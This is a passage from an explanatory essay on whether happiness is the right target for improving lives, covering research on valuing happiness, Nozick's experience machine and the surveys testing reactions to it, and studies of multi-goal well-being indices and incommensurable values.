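The second study was an experiment with 69 women. Half read a fake newspaper article saying that happiness makes people successful, healthy and popular, and half read the same article with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. They then watched either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a film about a man whose wife suddenly dies. The happiness article made no clear difference to how women felt during the sad film. But among the 35 women who watched the skater, those who had read the happiness article felt less happy than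 the others and were more disappointed with their own feelings (3.1 against 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 9). This group was very small, and all of them were young women in the United States.

Later studies have only partly agreed. Jarrett (2013), in *Can you will yourself happier?*, describes two experiments by Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon, who suspected that the choice of Stravinsky explained Schooler's result. They had 167 people listen to either *The Rite of Spring* or a cheerful piece by Aaron Copland. People who tried to lift their mood while listening to the Copland reported a better mood than every other group, including those who heard it without trying. In the second experiment, 68 people listened to music they had chosen, in five sessions over two weeks, and only those who tried to become happier did. Jarrett points out that the first experiment did not measure mood beforehand,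 and that in the second the people who did not try were slightly happier to begin with, so they may have had less room to improve.

Surveys using the questionnaire from Mauss's first study have mixed results too. Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, surveyed 683 people and found some of the expected links between valuing happiness and lower well-being, but people who arranged their days around things they enjoy were happier and less depressed. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* reports that, among Spanish women, valuing happiness was linked to negative feelings but not to the other two measures of well-being.

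A likely reason for the confusion is that the questionnaire mixes two attitudes. Zerwas, Ford and colleagues separated them in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (2024), using data from 1,815 people. They distinguished aspiring to happiness, or regarding it as a very important goal, from concern about happiness, which they measured with statements like "If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me". Across the three samples in which they compared these attitudes with well-being, the correlation was −0.44 for concern and close to zero (−0.05) for aspiring.

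In one of these samples, 159 women kept a diary for eight days and recorded how they felt about their reactions to the best event of each day. The more concerned women were more often disappointed or upset with their reactions, and women who felt this way had lower well-being six months after the study began. This fits the mechanism that Mauss, who also worked on the later study, had proposed. The result does not prove that concern causes unhappiness, since unhappy people have more reason to be concerned, but most of the links remained when Zerwas and colleagues controlled for a general tendency to worry.

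The largest study followed 8,331 Dutch adults from 2019 to 2023. Huang (2024), in *Does Valuing Happiness Lead to Well-Being?*, found that people who valued happiness more were generally better off on every measure, contrary to what Mauss's first study would suggest. But when people valued happiness more than usual for them, their life satisfaction a year later was no different, and they had more good feelings and more bad ones. Mill's warning looks too strong as a general rule. Wanting to be happy seems mostly harmless and may even help when the activity is pleasant. The harm seems to come from repeatedly checking one's feelings and judging them inadequate.

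### Judging by happiness without aiming at it

Hedonism could still be true even if Mill was entirely right and nobody who aimed at happiness ever reached it. Trying to fall asleep tends to keep people awake, but an insomniac should still want to sleep. She should read a dull book, and judge whether that was a good idea by whether she slept. In the same way, happiness can be the standard for judging a life even if the person living it should think about music, friends or work. People who raise the paradox already use this standard, because their complaint is that those who chase pleasure end up with less of it.

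Philosophers describe this as the difference between a standard of judgement, which determines what makes one act or way of life better than another, and a decision procedure, which a person uses to choose. Both Mill and Sidgwick kept happiness as the standard. Mill wrote that even in his depression he had never doubted that happiness was the test of all rules of conduct, and Sidgwick observed that people need not consciously aim at the end that supplies the test.

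In a 1984 paper on alienation and morality, Peter Railton described a "sophisticated hedonist" who plays tennis to win and sees friends because he cares about them, with no thought of his own pleasure. He remains a hedonist because he would change how he lives if he came to believe another life would make him happier. Someone who would leave a friend on these terms might not seem much of a friend. The hedonist can reply that, if this condition spoils friendships, the happiest life includes loyalties that one would keep even when they made one less happy. If believing in hedonism made people unhappy, hedonism would imply that they should forget it. Derek Parfit called such a theory "self-effacing" and argued that it could still be true even if believing it was bad for people.

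The reply is even stronger when one person tries to make another happy. A host can spend a week planning a party for her guests to enjoy while the guests think only about the food and the conversation. A government or a machine would not make itself less happy by monitoring other people's happiness either, but it would have to be careful how it measured that happiness. Edgeworth's imaginary device recorded pleasure without bothering anyone. The closest that Schooler and colleagues could get to it was the slider, and people who used the slider reported less happiness. A rule that relied on frequent questions, or told people how happy they ought to be by now, could produce the same concern that Zerwas and colleagues found in unhappy people.

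So the paradox does not refute hedonism, but the defence requires accepting that a fixed target does not provide a fixed set of instructions. The goal of making a person as happy as possible does not determine whether she should try to enjoy the music. The answer may depend on whether it is Copland or Stravinsky and whether she is inclined to worry about her feelings, and it could change if she adapts to the music or reads an article about the benefits of happiness. The target and the way of scoring results can stay the same, but the methods have to change with the evidence, and whoever chooses them needs to forecast what will work for this person, at this time, and for how long.

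## The experience machine and whether happiness is all people want

Suppose somebody overcame these practical difficulties and built a machine that could give each person the experiences they would most enjoy, for the rest of their life. If happiness is the right target, a rule for making people happy should put everyone in the machine. Many philosophers think this would be a terrible mistake, and conclude that happiness cannot be the only thing that is good for people.

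Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) describes a person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. While inside, she believes she is really writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. She chooses her experiences two years at a time, from a large library if she runs out of ideas, and comes out briefly to make each new choice. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after them. In a second version, from 1989, the choice is for life and friendly aliens provide the machines.

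Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in, and he suggested three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave, kind or witty. And the machine limits them to a world that other people have made up, with no contact with anything deeper.

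Nozick then imagined further machines that would meet some of these complaints. A "transformation machine" would turn a person into whoever she wanted to be, so she could become brave before getting into the tank. Nozick thought nobody would do this and then plug in, so something must matter besides our experiences and what we are like. Perhaps people want to make a difference to the world, so he imagined a "result machine" that would bring about whatever a person would have achieved by her own efforts, such as a new vaccine. This still disturbed him, because the machines would be living people's lives for them. He suggested that people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

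Nozick gave little argument for this last step, and someone who cares mainly about stopping a disease might gladly use the result machine. He also didn't object to a short time in the experience machine, which could be enjoyable or teach people something. He asked whether a whole life inside would be the best life a person could have.

### From what people choose to what is good for them

To get from this story to the falsehood of hedonism, one has to move from what people would choose to what they value, and from there to what is good for them. The full argument goes roughly like this:

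1. If they ignore their responsibilities to others, most reasonable people would choose reality over the machine.
2. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that it is good for a person, apart from any pleasure it brings.
4. According to hedonism, only pleasure and the absence of pain are good for a person.

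If the claims other than hedonism are all true, hedonism is false. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) state the claims about choosing and valuing in a similar way, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* adds the step from those claims to what is good.

Any of these steps could fail. People might refuse because the tank frightens them, in which case their refusal would not show how much they value reality. They might also value reality without being better off for having it, just as Parfit's well-wisher wants the stranger to recover but is no better off when that happens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people value wealth too, but it does not follow that people who don't are mistaken.

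Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, thinks Nozick had a shorter argument in mind: plugging in would not be best for a person, hedonism implies that it would be, and so hedonism is false. On this reading, Nozick asks what we would choose only to help us see that the machine would not be best for us. Someone might refuse out of an irrational horror of electrodes and still be right that life in the tank would be worse for her. In 1989 Nozick wrote that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", which supports Bramble's reading. Fred Feldman objects that Nozick never mentions well-being in the 1974 text and discusses only what matters to us, though Feldman concedes that the 1989 book is about value.

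The shorter argument relies entirely on readers finding it obvious that life in the machine would not be best. If that reaction depends on irrelevant details of the story, we have less reason to trust it, so surveys are still relevant to the argument.

The argument also applies to views other than hedonism. Kraut (2024) describes a view he calls "experientialism", on which well-being consists of many kinds of good experience, and pleasure is only one of them. Adding awe or the feeling of understanding to the list does not avoid the objection, because the machine can supply those experiences too. Making life satisfaction the target would not avoid it either, since people in the machine would presumably rate their lives very highly.

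### Asking people whether they would plug in

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the experience machine story to test people's reactions. He asked undergraduates to imagine a stranger telling them that their brain had been plugged into the machine by mistake and that everything they had lived through was a computer program. Even the boring parts, such as queuing for concert tickets, were there to make later pleasures greater. In the wording quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), they could stay connected and forget the conversation, or return to their real life.

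Each student read one of three versions, with 24 students per version. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results.

| What students learned about their real life | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If contact with reality mattered more than anything else, most students should have left the machine in every version. If only pleasure mattered, most should have left for Monaco. De Brigard explains the results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. He argues that the same bias explains why people refuse to plug into Nozick's machine, so their refusal is not evidence that they value reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that people may simply dislike the risk.

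Samples of 24 are too small to establish much. If 12 out of 24 students choose Monaco, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. The prison scenario also differs from Nozick's in more than the status quo, since hardly anyone's present life is as bad as life in a maximum security prison. Some comparisons between the prison result and the large majority who reject Nozick's machine overlook this.

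Status quo bias also appears in other settings. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. When offered a swap, only about 10 per cent accepted, although about half should have received the item they liked less. In Weijers's own reversed version of the experience machine, you learn at a conference that you are in a machine, and you take a pill that brings you out. Reality is a little duller than the life you knew, and most of your friends and family are in machines of their own or never existed. Weijers found that far more people would go back into this machine than would enter Nozick's.

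Reversing the story like this is a standard test for status quo bias, but here the person who chooses reality also loses almost everyone she loves. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) also objects that if people favour whatever they already have, De Brigard's version merely biases their answers towards the machine by making it the status quo.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the tilt in both directions. He handed out surveys to first-year marketing and philosophy students, each of whom read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 preferred reality and only 16 per cent would plug in. Another group read about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences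 happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good, and he will forget having chosen. Asked what would be best for Boris himself, 54.5 per cent of students picked the machine. (Rowland puts this group at 82 students, but a note in Weijers's paper implies 77, which fits the percentage exactly: 42 out of 77.)

In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) broke the difference of about 40 points into stages. Removing distractions from the story, while still asking people about themselves, accounted for about 16 points. Asking about a stranger added 12, and dividing the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last change isolates the effect of the status quo, although people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. The evidence that the last change had an effect is not strong. In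 a 2011 run, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for the stranger, Boris, when his past was evenly divided, compared with 45 of 93 when it was not, a difference on the border of statistical significance. So attachment to the status quo probably explains some of the refusals, but the experiments do not show that it explains most of them.

### Did people imagine the right case?

Many people who refuse the machine have not accepted the thought experiment as written. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of the students who rejected Nozick's version in Weijers's study gave reasons that contradicted it, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Another 10 per cent seemed to have imagined something more frightening than Nozick described. Some of these students called the machine unnatural, but that is close to one of Nozick's own reasons and perhaps should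 not count as a mistake. Another 9 per cent said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist could give.

Philosophers are not much better than other people at responding to the experience machine story as described. Guido Löhr gave several versions of it to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. He found failures of imagination in the answers of 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39 per cent of the non-philosophers who did. One philosopher refused because his girlfriend would be sad, although the story is supposed to set aside effects on other people. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions than the non-philosophers' answers. These results undermine the reply that experts' intuitions are safe from the problems found in student surveys.

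Still, these failures do not remove the majority for reality. If we discard every refusal in Weijers's study that falls into any of the three groups, and keep all 13 acceptances without checking the reasons behind them, at least 31 refusals remain. About 70 per cent of the remaining students therefore chose reality, down from 84 per cent, even though this way of discarding answers strongly favours hedonism.

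The technology itself may put people off. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that provides pleasurable experiences and another that improves a person's overall functioning. They found that 29 per cent would use the machine, 53 per cent would take the experience pill and 89 per cent would take the functioning pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who takes the experience pill still sees and lives in the real world. People who accept that pill but refuse the machine may therefore care a lot about contact with reality, even though they give up feelings that fit their situation.

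Others may refuse because they do not want to lose the people they know. In a survey of 140 Americans, Weijers offered a machine that would be much more enjoyable than real life and would include improved versions of their favourite people. Forty-two per cent thought it would be best for them to accept. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already gone into machines and could no longer be reached. Of these, 68 per cent would accept.

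The philosopher Basil Smith argues that this sort of preference is not a bias. A mother who refuses to exchange her children for strangers she would enjoy more is not necessarily making an error about the status quo. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, accepts that a wish to keep one's relationships and familiar places would explain the earlier results, including his own, about as well as status quo bias does. But he points out that people might want only the experience of continuing their relationships, which a machine could supply. Many people in the second survey evidently preferred simulated relatives to no relatives. About a third still chose reality, though it offered less pleasure and none of the people they already loved.

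### How much does reality have to matter?

Someone can accept the machine without being a hedonist. Rowland describes a view on which reality is good for people in itself, but a large amount of pleasure can outweigh it. Suppose the machine would give Boris 10 units of pleasure, real life would give him 6, and contact with reality is worth 3 units to him. Real life would then be worth 9 units in total, so the machine would still be better for him.

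| | Pleasure | Contact with reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Real life | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Most of Weijers's students could have reasoned that Boris should choose the machine but that hedonism is still false, because pleasure is not the only thing that counts. The same reasoning would also explain why De Brigard's students were so reluctant to leave the machine for prison.

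Rowland therefore changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy. He asked 81 people recruited online what would be best for Boris, and 73 chose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven seemed either to have ticked the wrong box or to have thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

A hedonist should say that neither life is better, but Rowland's survey had no box for that answer, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a serious flaw. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes. He had also asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. This is a good reply to the complaint about the missing box, but it does not answer what Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*,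 call the "freebie problem". If people lose nothing by choosing reality, even someone who thinks hedonism is probably true has a reason to choose it, in case hedonism is false. A large majority could therefore choose reality because they care about it very slightly, or merely because they are unsure about hedonism.

Rowland's 90 per cent and Weijers's 54.5 per cent are therefore compatible. Most people seem to value contact with reality when pleasure is equal, but many would give it up for a much more enjoyable life. The surveys do not support the old view that nearly everyone would reject the machine whatever it offered. They also do not show that people care only about pleasure, since 45.5 per cent of students chose reality for Boris even though he had been much happier in the machine.

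### Why people might distrust the machine even if hedonism were true

A hedonist can accept that most people object to the machine and try to explain why they would do so even if only pleasure were good for them. Matthew Silverstein starts from the paradox of hedonism, the idea that caring about friends, work and the truth makes people happier than chasing happiness does. If so, people's desires for these things should grow stronger over time and their desire for happiness weaker. Silverstein thinks that our intuitions about well-being follow our desires. If he is right, people would come to feel that reality was good in itself because wanting it had usually made them happy.

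Roger Crisp suggests that evolution may explain why people feel that real friendship and achievement are good in themselves, whether or not they are. Early humans who valued honesty and openness would have been harder to deceive. Those who valued accomplishment for its own sake would have become better hunters, and the group would have rewarded them with food and status. Their descendants might then have inherited these values.

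Bramble thinks these explanations are incomplete. They might explain why people want contact with reality for themselves, but not why they think it would be good for a complete stranger. He also finds the machine objectionable himself, though he doubts he has the desires that supposedly cause this reaction. He then asks which intuitions would survive being explained away like this. Evolution would also have favoured creatures that found injury bad, yet hedonists don't conclude that pain is harmless. They might answer that we learn how bad pain is by feeling it, whereas nobody can feel the difference between reality and a perfect illusion. This distinction is reasonable, but it comes close to assuming that only what we feel can be good or bad for us.

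The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a separate worry about Silverstein's argument. If he means that the desire for pleasure fully explains why people refuse to plug in, he has to explain why they turn down the option they believe would be more pleasant, and he may have to appeal to unconscious motives for which there is no evidence. The weaker claim that people refuse partly to avoid the immediate distress of plugging in is more plausible. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect instead that moral judgements influence people's answers. Someone who writes a real novel gives other people something to read, so we may admire her life more even if it is no better for her. Telling people to ignore the effects on others may not prevent this.

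These explanations give us some reason to be less confident in the intuition, but they do not show that it is wrong or provide any evidence that pleasure is the only good.

Hedonists can also deny that their theory recommends the machine. Feldman proposed a version in which pleasure counts for more when the person takes it in something true. If false pleasures count for half, 10 units of pleasure in the machine are worth only 5, and a real life with 6 units is better. The drawback is that the value of a life no longer depends only on how it feels. Anyone applying a rule based on Feldman's theory would have to check whether a man's wife was faithful, as well as whether he was happily married.

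Bramble also considers whether the machine might be unable to produce the full pleasures of love and friendship, because simulated people would lack the subtlety of real ones. Even if so, the missing pleasures would have to outweigh all the extra pleasure the machine could supply. And in Nozick's story, the machine can reproduce the experience of loving and being loved.

### A pill that gives the joy of discovery

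Yudkowsky, who had criticised Hibbard's plan for machines that value human happiness, gives a smaller version of the problem in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and Yudkowsky said he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky thought this was possible, and said he would in that case make sure never to take one.

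The pill is a useful case because a person can take it without entering a tank or leaving her family and friends, so losing them cannot be her reason for objecting. She gives up only the discovery. One reader of the essay doubted that such a pill could work, since the person would look for an accomplishment to go with the joy and find none. A pill that also created a false memory would solve this problem, but it would be more like the experience machine.

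Yudkowsky uses the case to argue against the claim that everything people value reduces to happiness. He agrees that happiness is involved in most decisions and might even be the most important consequence in all of them, but the claim requires it to be the *only* consequence that matters. Suppose a scientist cares ten times as much about the joy as about the discovery. She may well take the pill if it offers much more joy. But if the joy would be equal, she will prefer to discover something, which shows that she values something besides happiness. By the same reasoning, even if a majority chose the machine in Boris's case, that would not show that hedonism is true.

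Even if caring about real discoveries makes Yudkowsky happy, happiness need not be his reason for caring about them, because something can result from an action without being the reason for it. He gives the example of taking a painkiller so that he can go on writing. He is glad to be rid of the headache, but that may not be the main reason he takes the painkiller. And if people always aim at happiness by definition, the claim that they do cannot help predict whether he will take a pill that he expects to bring him more joy than science would. He refuses that pill.

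Yudkowsky does not think discovery is valuable without anyone to enjoy it, nor would he value beautiful pictures on a screen in a locked room if nobody ever saw them. His intuition is that full value needs both the achievement and the person's joy in it. This resembles Parfit's way of combining the rival theories, and it creates the same problem for a rule that scores each good separately. Yudkowsky also thinks people have many such values, including art, love and freedom, none of which reduces to another.

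The pill example is a weaker objection to hedonism about well-being. Yudkowsky explains what he values and what sort of future he wants, but a person can value something that does not benefit her. A hedonist could say that a scientist who refuses the pill sacrifices some of her own well-being for the truth, much as a firefighter risks his safety for a stranger. A hedonist who says this concedes that happiness is not all she wants. Anyone who wanted to make the scientist happy would then have to decide whether to give her the pill against her wishes or without telling her. Yudkowsky considers this an important problem if some agents become powerful enough to improve people's lives without their knowledge.

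### Why getting what one wants may not be enough

Desire theory seems to offer an easy explanation of why the machine would be bad for most people. They want real friends and real achievements, and the machine would not give them either. Philosophers often treat Nozick's story as a reason to move from hedonism to some version of this theory.

Bramble argues that the experience machine is a problem for desire theory too. Some people say they would be happy to plug in. If they have no desire for contact with reality, a simple desire theory implies that the machine would be best for them. Bramble thinks most of us would reject this. We would feel that these people were missing out on something, and that their mistake was not just misunderstanding their own preferences. If that is right, contact with reality is good for people whether or not they want it, as Nozick believed, and the machine is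 an objection to both hedonism and desire theory.

A desire theorist might reply that people would want reality if they understood what they were giving up. But someone could know everything about both lives and still choose the machine, just as Rawls's mathematician chooses to count blades of grass. The theorist could instead accept that the machine would be best for such a person. This is easier to believe if, for example, she is in constant pain that no doctor can treat. Exploratory results from Weijers's survey of 140 people suggest that those who had felt depressed during the past week were more willing to plug in, although he tested many traits and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

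It is also unclear how many people share Bramble's reaction. Nearly half of Weijers's students said real life would be best for Boris, though they had read nothing about whether he cared about reality. Some may have thought reality was good for him whatever he wanted, but others may have assumed he wanted what most people want.

The disagreement greatly affects what a fixed rule would do. A rule that maximised pleasure would put everyone in the machine, including people who wanted to stay out. A rule based on desires would admit only volunteers, though more people might volunteer once their families had gone in. A rule based on an objective list that included contact with reality would count the loss of that contact even for a volunteer who was delighted with her life in the machine, and the rule's author would have to decide how much pleasure could make up for it.

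## Goals besides happiness and the attempt to score them together

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest. Unlike the experience machine, the study used choices that many people face, such as between a job that pays well and a job that leaves them time to sleep. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a national sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University.

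### Choosing the option that seems less happy

In one scenario, two jobs differed only in their hours and pay. One paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep before a working day. The other paid $140,000, but meant working at unusual hours and sleeping for about 6. People said which job they thought would make them happier and which they thought they would choose. (The wording of the happiness question varied, and some people answered about life satisfaction instead.)

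| | Denver patients | National sample | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happier with more sleep, would choose it | 58% | 74% | 29% |
| Happier with more money, would choose it | 29% | 18% | 46% |
| Happier with more sleep, would choose the money | 12% | 7% | 23% |
| Happier with more money, would choose the sleep | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The student column leaves out the 8 per cent who expected to be equally happy in either job. Most people chose the job they thought would make them happier. When their choice and their prediction differed, they almost always expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money. Carelessness alone should have produced mismatches in both directions.

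Across all 13 scenarios, choices matched predicted happiness 83 per cent of the time, but the rate varied with what was at stake. Only 5 per cent of students chose against their predicted happiness when the choice was between an apple and an orange, compared with 38 per cent when it was between following their interests and taking a more practical career path. The overall mismatch of 17 per cent probably understates how many people would give up some happiness on the right terms. Some patients chose between an easier life with a good income and a life of sacrifice that would leave a legacy, at three different incomes. About 12 per cent chose against their predicted happiness at each income, but 22 per cent did so for at least one of the three.

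The students also rated how each option would affect eleven other parts of their lives. Their own happiness was easily the best predictor of what they chose. Each extra point of happiness on a seven-point scale was associated with an increase of 0.46 points on the six-point choice scale, compared with 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the happiness of one's family, and 0.06 for social status. Happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices, and all twelve ratings together explained 41 per cent. The other ratings mattered more in the career scenario, where adding them raised the share explained from 24 to 37 per cent.

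A hedonist can reply, as with the discovery pill, that people sometimes give up some of their own good for something else they value. This reply is more plausible for a mother who takes the better-paid job for her children's sake than for someone who wants control over her own life.

The jobs were imaginary, so nobody who chose more sleep gave up a real $60,000, and people might choose differently with real money. Answering both questions together may also have exaggerated the contrast. The share of people choosing an option differed from the share expecting it to make them happier by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and by 7.4 points when different people answered each.

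The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues interpret similar results as mistakes, because they think people give too much weight to things they can count, such as a salary, and too little to how they will feel. Only 7 per cent of the Cornell students said that any mismatch in their own answers was a mistake, although 23 per cent thought they would regret it. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the study, considers whether social or moral pressure led people to hide what they really wanted. It argues that such pressure would probably have favoured the lower-paid option, whereas people tended to choose the higher-paid one.

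Mismatches between predicted happiness and choice are common and consistent enough to cause trouble for anyone who wants to help. A careers adviser who always recommended the job with the highest predicted happiness would often recommend one the client would turn down, and this would happen most often with the most important decisions.

### Giving every goal a weight

If people care about purpose, freedom and their families as well as their own happiness, the obvious solution is to score each goal separately. A well-being index rates a person's situation on each goal, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. For example, a woman who could work part-time near home, become a hospice nurse or open a bakery might rate each option from 0 to 10 on each goal.

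| | Her happiness | Purpose | Her family's happiness | Score, weights 60/20/20 | Score, weights 40/40/20 | Score, weights 40/20/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time job | 7 | 3 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 | **6.6** |
| Hospice nurse | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5.8 | **6.6** | 5.8 |
| Bakery | 8 | 6 | 3 | **6.6** | 6.2 | 5.6 |

The weights are percentages, in the order of the first three columns. All three sets give her own happiness at least as much weight as anything else, but a different job scores highest under each. She could agree with her adviser about every rating in the table and still disagree about which job she should take.

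Economists can use prices to weight the things people buy, but purpose has no price. One substitute is to weight each part of life by how strongly it is associated with life satisfaction. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) warns that weights of this kind reflect statistical association, which is different from how much each thing ought to count. They also would not help the woman, because they value purpose only as far as it goes with satisfaction, and the separate term was added because people might want purpose for itself.

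In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012, final version 2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tried to get the weights from people's preferences instead. They collected 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, and analysed answers from 4,608 Americans. Each person chose repeatedly between two options for the next four years of their life, which differed in two to six aspects. One option might be slightly better for their health and the other much better for their social life. A computer picked the aspects and the size of the differences at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each aspect affected people's choices when everything else stayed the same.

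| Aspect of a person's own life | Weight | Rank out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 | 1 |
| Your health | 0.42 | 3 |
| Being a good person and living by your values | 0.40 | 4 |
| Your financial security | 0.34 | 6 |
| Having many options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 | 9 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 | 11 |
| Not feeling anxious | 0.13 | 92 |

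A weight of 0.42 for health means that people's answers moved by 42 per cent of the choice scale when health went from much better under one option to much better under the other. How much of the time a person feels happy ranked 31st. The top entry overlaps with several others, which is a problem for anyone adding them all up.

Social status came close to last, with a weight near zero, although it had been one of the four best predictors of choice after happiness in the study of Cornell students. The difference in method may explain this. The students rated how each job would affect their status, and the researchers then found that these ratings helped predict their choices. In the later survey, people had to choose openly between status and something like their health. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that people answered according to the preferences they would like to have. Survey results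 can't settle whether a rule should serve those preferences or the ones that show up in people's choices, so whoever writes the rule would have to decide.

The weights also depended on who was answering and whether they imagined making a personal decision or voting on a national policy. A sense of purpose ranked 9th among people who regularly attended religious services and 72nd among those who did not. Life satisfaction ranked 5th for people on higher incomes and 41st for people on lower ones. In the policy votes, freedom from corruption and injustice had the largest weight overall, though liberals put the condition of animals and the environment first and conservatives put it 113th. For personal decisions, the groups' weights were broadly similar, and all of them gave high weights to family, health and security.

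*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the newest study in this line and a much larger one, collected over a million choices from 3,358 people. Each person rated aspects of their life from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes from those ratings, such as four more points of one aspect or five of another. Parents valued a one-point improvement in their children's health as much as 67 points of the average aspect. Life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average, and status was again near the bottom. Some people may have given answers that made them look good. In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked participants which aspects people would be embarrassed to admit wanting, and found that this embarrassment could explain about 15 per cent of the variation in the weights. Correcting for it left the order of the aspects mostly unchanged.

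### Why the weights do not stay put

It would be a mistake to copy these weights into a permanent rule. The theory behind them applies only to small changes. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the levels of the different aspects of someone's life, and *u* is her utility function, then a small change in her life changes her utility by about

Σ (∂*u*/∂*w*ⱼ) Δ*w*ⱼ.

Each weight ∂*u*/∂*w*ⱼ is the value to her of a little more of one aspect, given what she already has, so it can change as soon as her circumstances do.

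Suppose a woman's well-being is her health multiplied by her companionship, and she has 4 units of each. A little more of either is worth the same to her, so a survey would give them equal weights, and the index would be their sum. A plan that raised her health to 9 and cut her companionship to 1 would raise the index from 8 to 10. But her well-being would fall from 16 to 9, because good health is not worth much to her when she is lonely. Under the usual assumption that people prefer a balance of goods to extremes, a fall in the index reliably means that someone is worse off, but a rise reliably means that they are better off only when the changes are small. A rule that tried to maximize the index would make large changes, for which the index is least reliable.

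In the 2025 study, people who had little of something usually gave more weight to getting more of it. Older people, for example, put more weight on physical health, probably because they had less of it. Benjamin and colleagues point out that tastes can have the opposite effect. Someone who loves excitement may arrange her life to have plenty of it and still want more than a cautious person does. People who rate their excitement the same could therefore give it a high weight or a low one.

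Overlapping goals cause a different problem. In the jobs example, suppose the adviser adds "a meaningful life" to the index, with the same ratings as purpose and a weight of 20. The part-time job won under the last set of weights in the table, but now the hospice job wins by 7.6 to 7.2, although nothing about the jobs or the woman has changed. A survey could test for overlap by asking people how much they would give up for more purpose, for more meaning, and for both together. If they would give up less for both together than the sum of the separate amounts, the two goals probably overlap. Benjamin and colleagues propose a test like this but had not yet worked out the survey wording.

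They also want governments to re-estimate the weights regularly, just as statisticians keep collecting new prices. This makes sense for a national index. It also means that the people who have done most to build an index with many terms do not think its weights could be set permanently.

### Is there a right set of weights?

Even a regularly updated index rests on the assumption that each person has a correct set of weights at any given time, and that better surveys would get closer to it. Some philosophers doubt this. Two goods are incommensurable if no common unit measures them both. It is hard to believe, for example, that raising a child contributes exactly twenty times as much to a good life as a beach holiday. But goods without a common unit can still be comparable. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang points out that a lifetime's achievement is clearly better for a person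 than a slice of apple pie, whether or not anyone can say by how much.

A more serious problem for an index comes from what Chang calls the small-improvement argument. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Somebody then adds whipped cream to the pie, which definitely makes it taste better. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the pie with cream would have to be better than the sorbet. But you may well still think that neither is better. In that case, the plain pie was neither better nor worse than the sorbet, nor exactly as good. Chang cites experimental work suggesting that people do make judgements like these.

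An index cannot represent this pattern. It gives each dessert a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. If the pie and the sorbet both score 10 and cream adds any amount, the pie with cream scores higher than the sorbet. Adding more items to the index or measuring its weights more precisely would not help. The same pattern seems to occur with careers. Someone torn between philosophy and law might still be torn if the law firm offered an extra $500 a year.

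Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that the options in such cases are "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare besides one being better, worse or equally good. To show that such options are comparable, Chang uses the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. It seems wrong to say that either was more creative, or that they were exactly equal. Chang then imagines a dreadful sculptor, who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him, and who improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no tiny improvement could make two comparable artists incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

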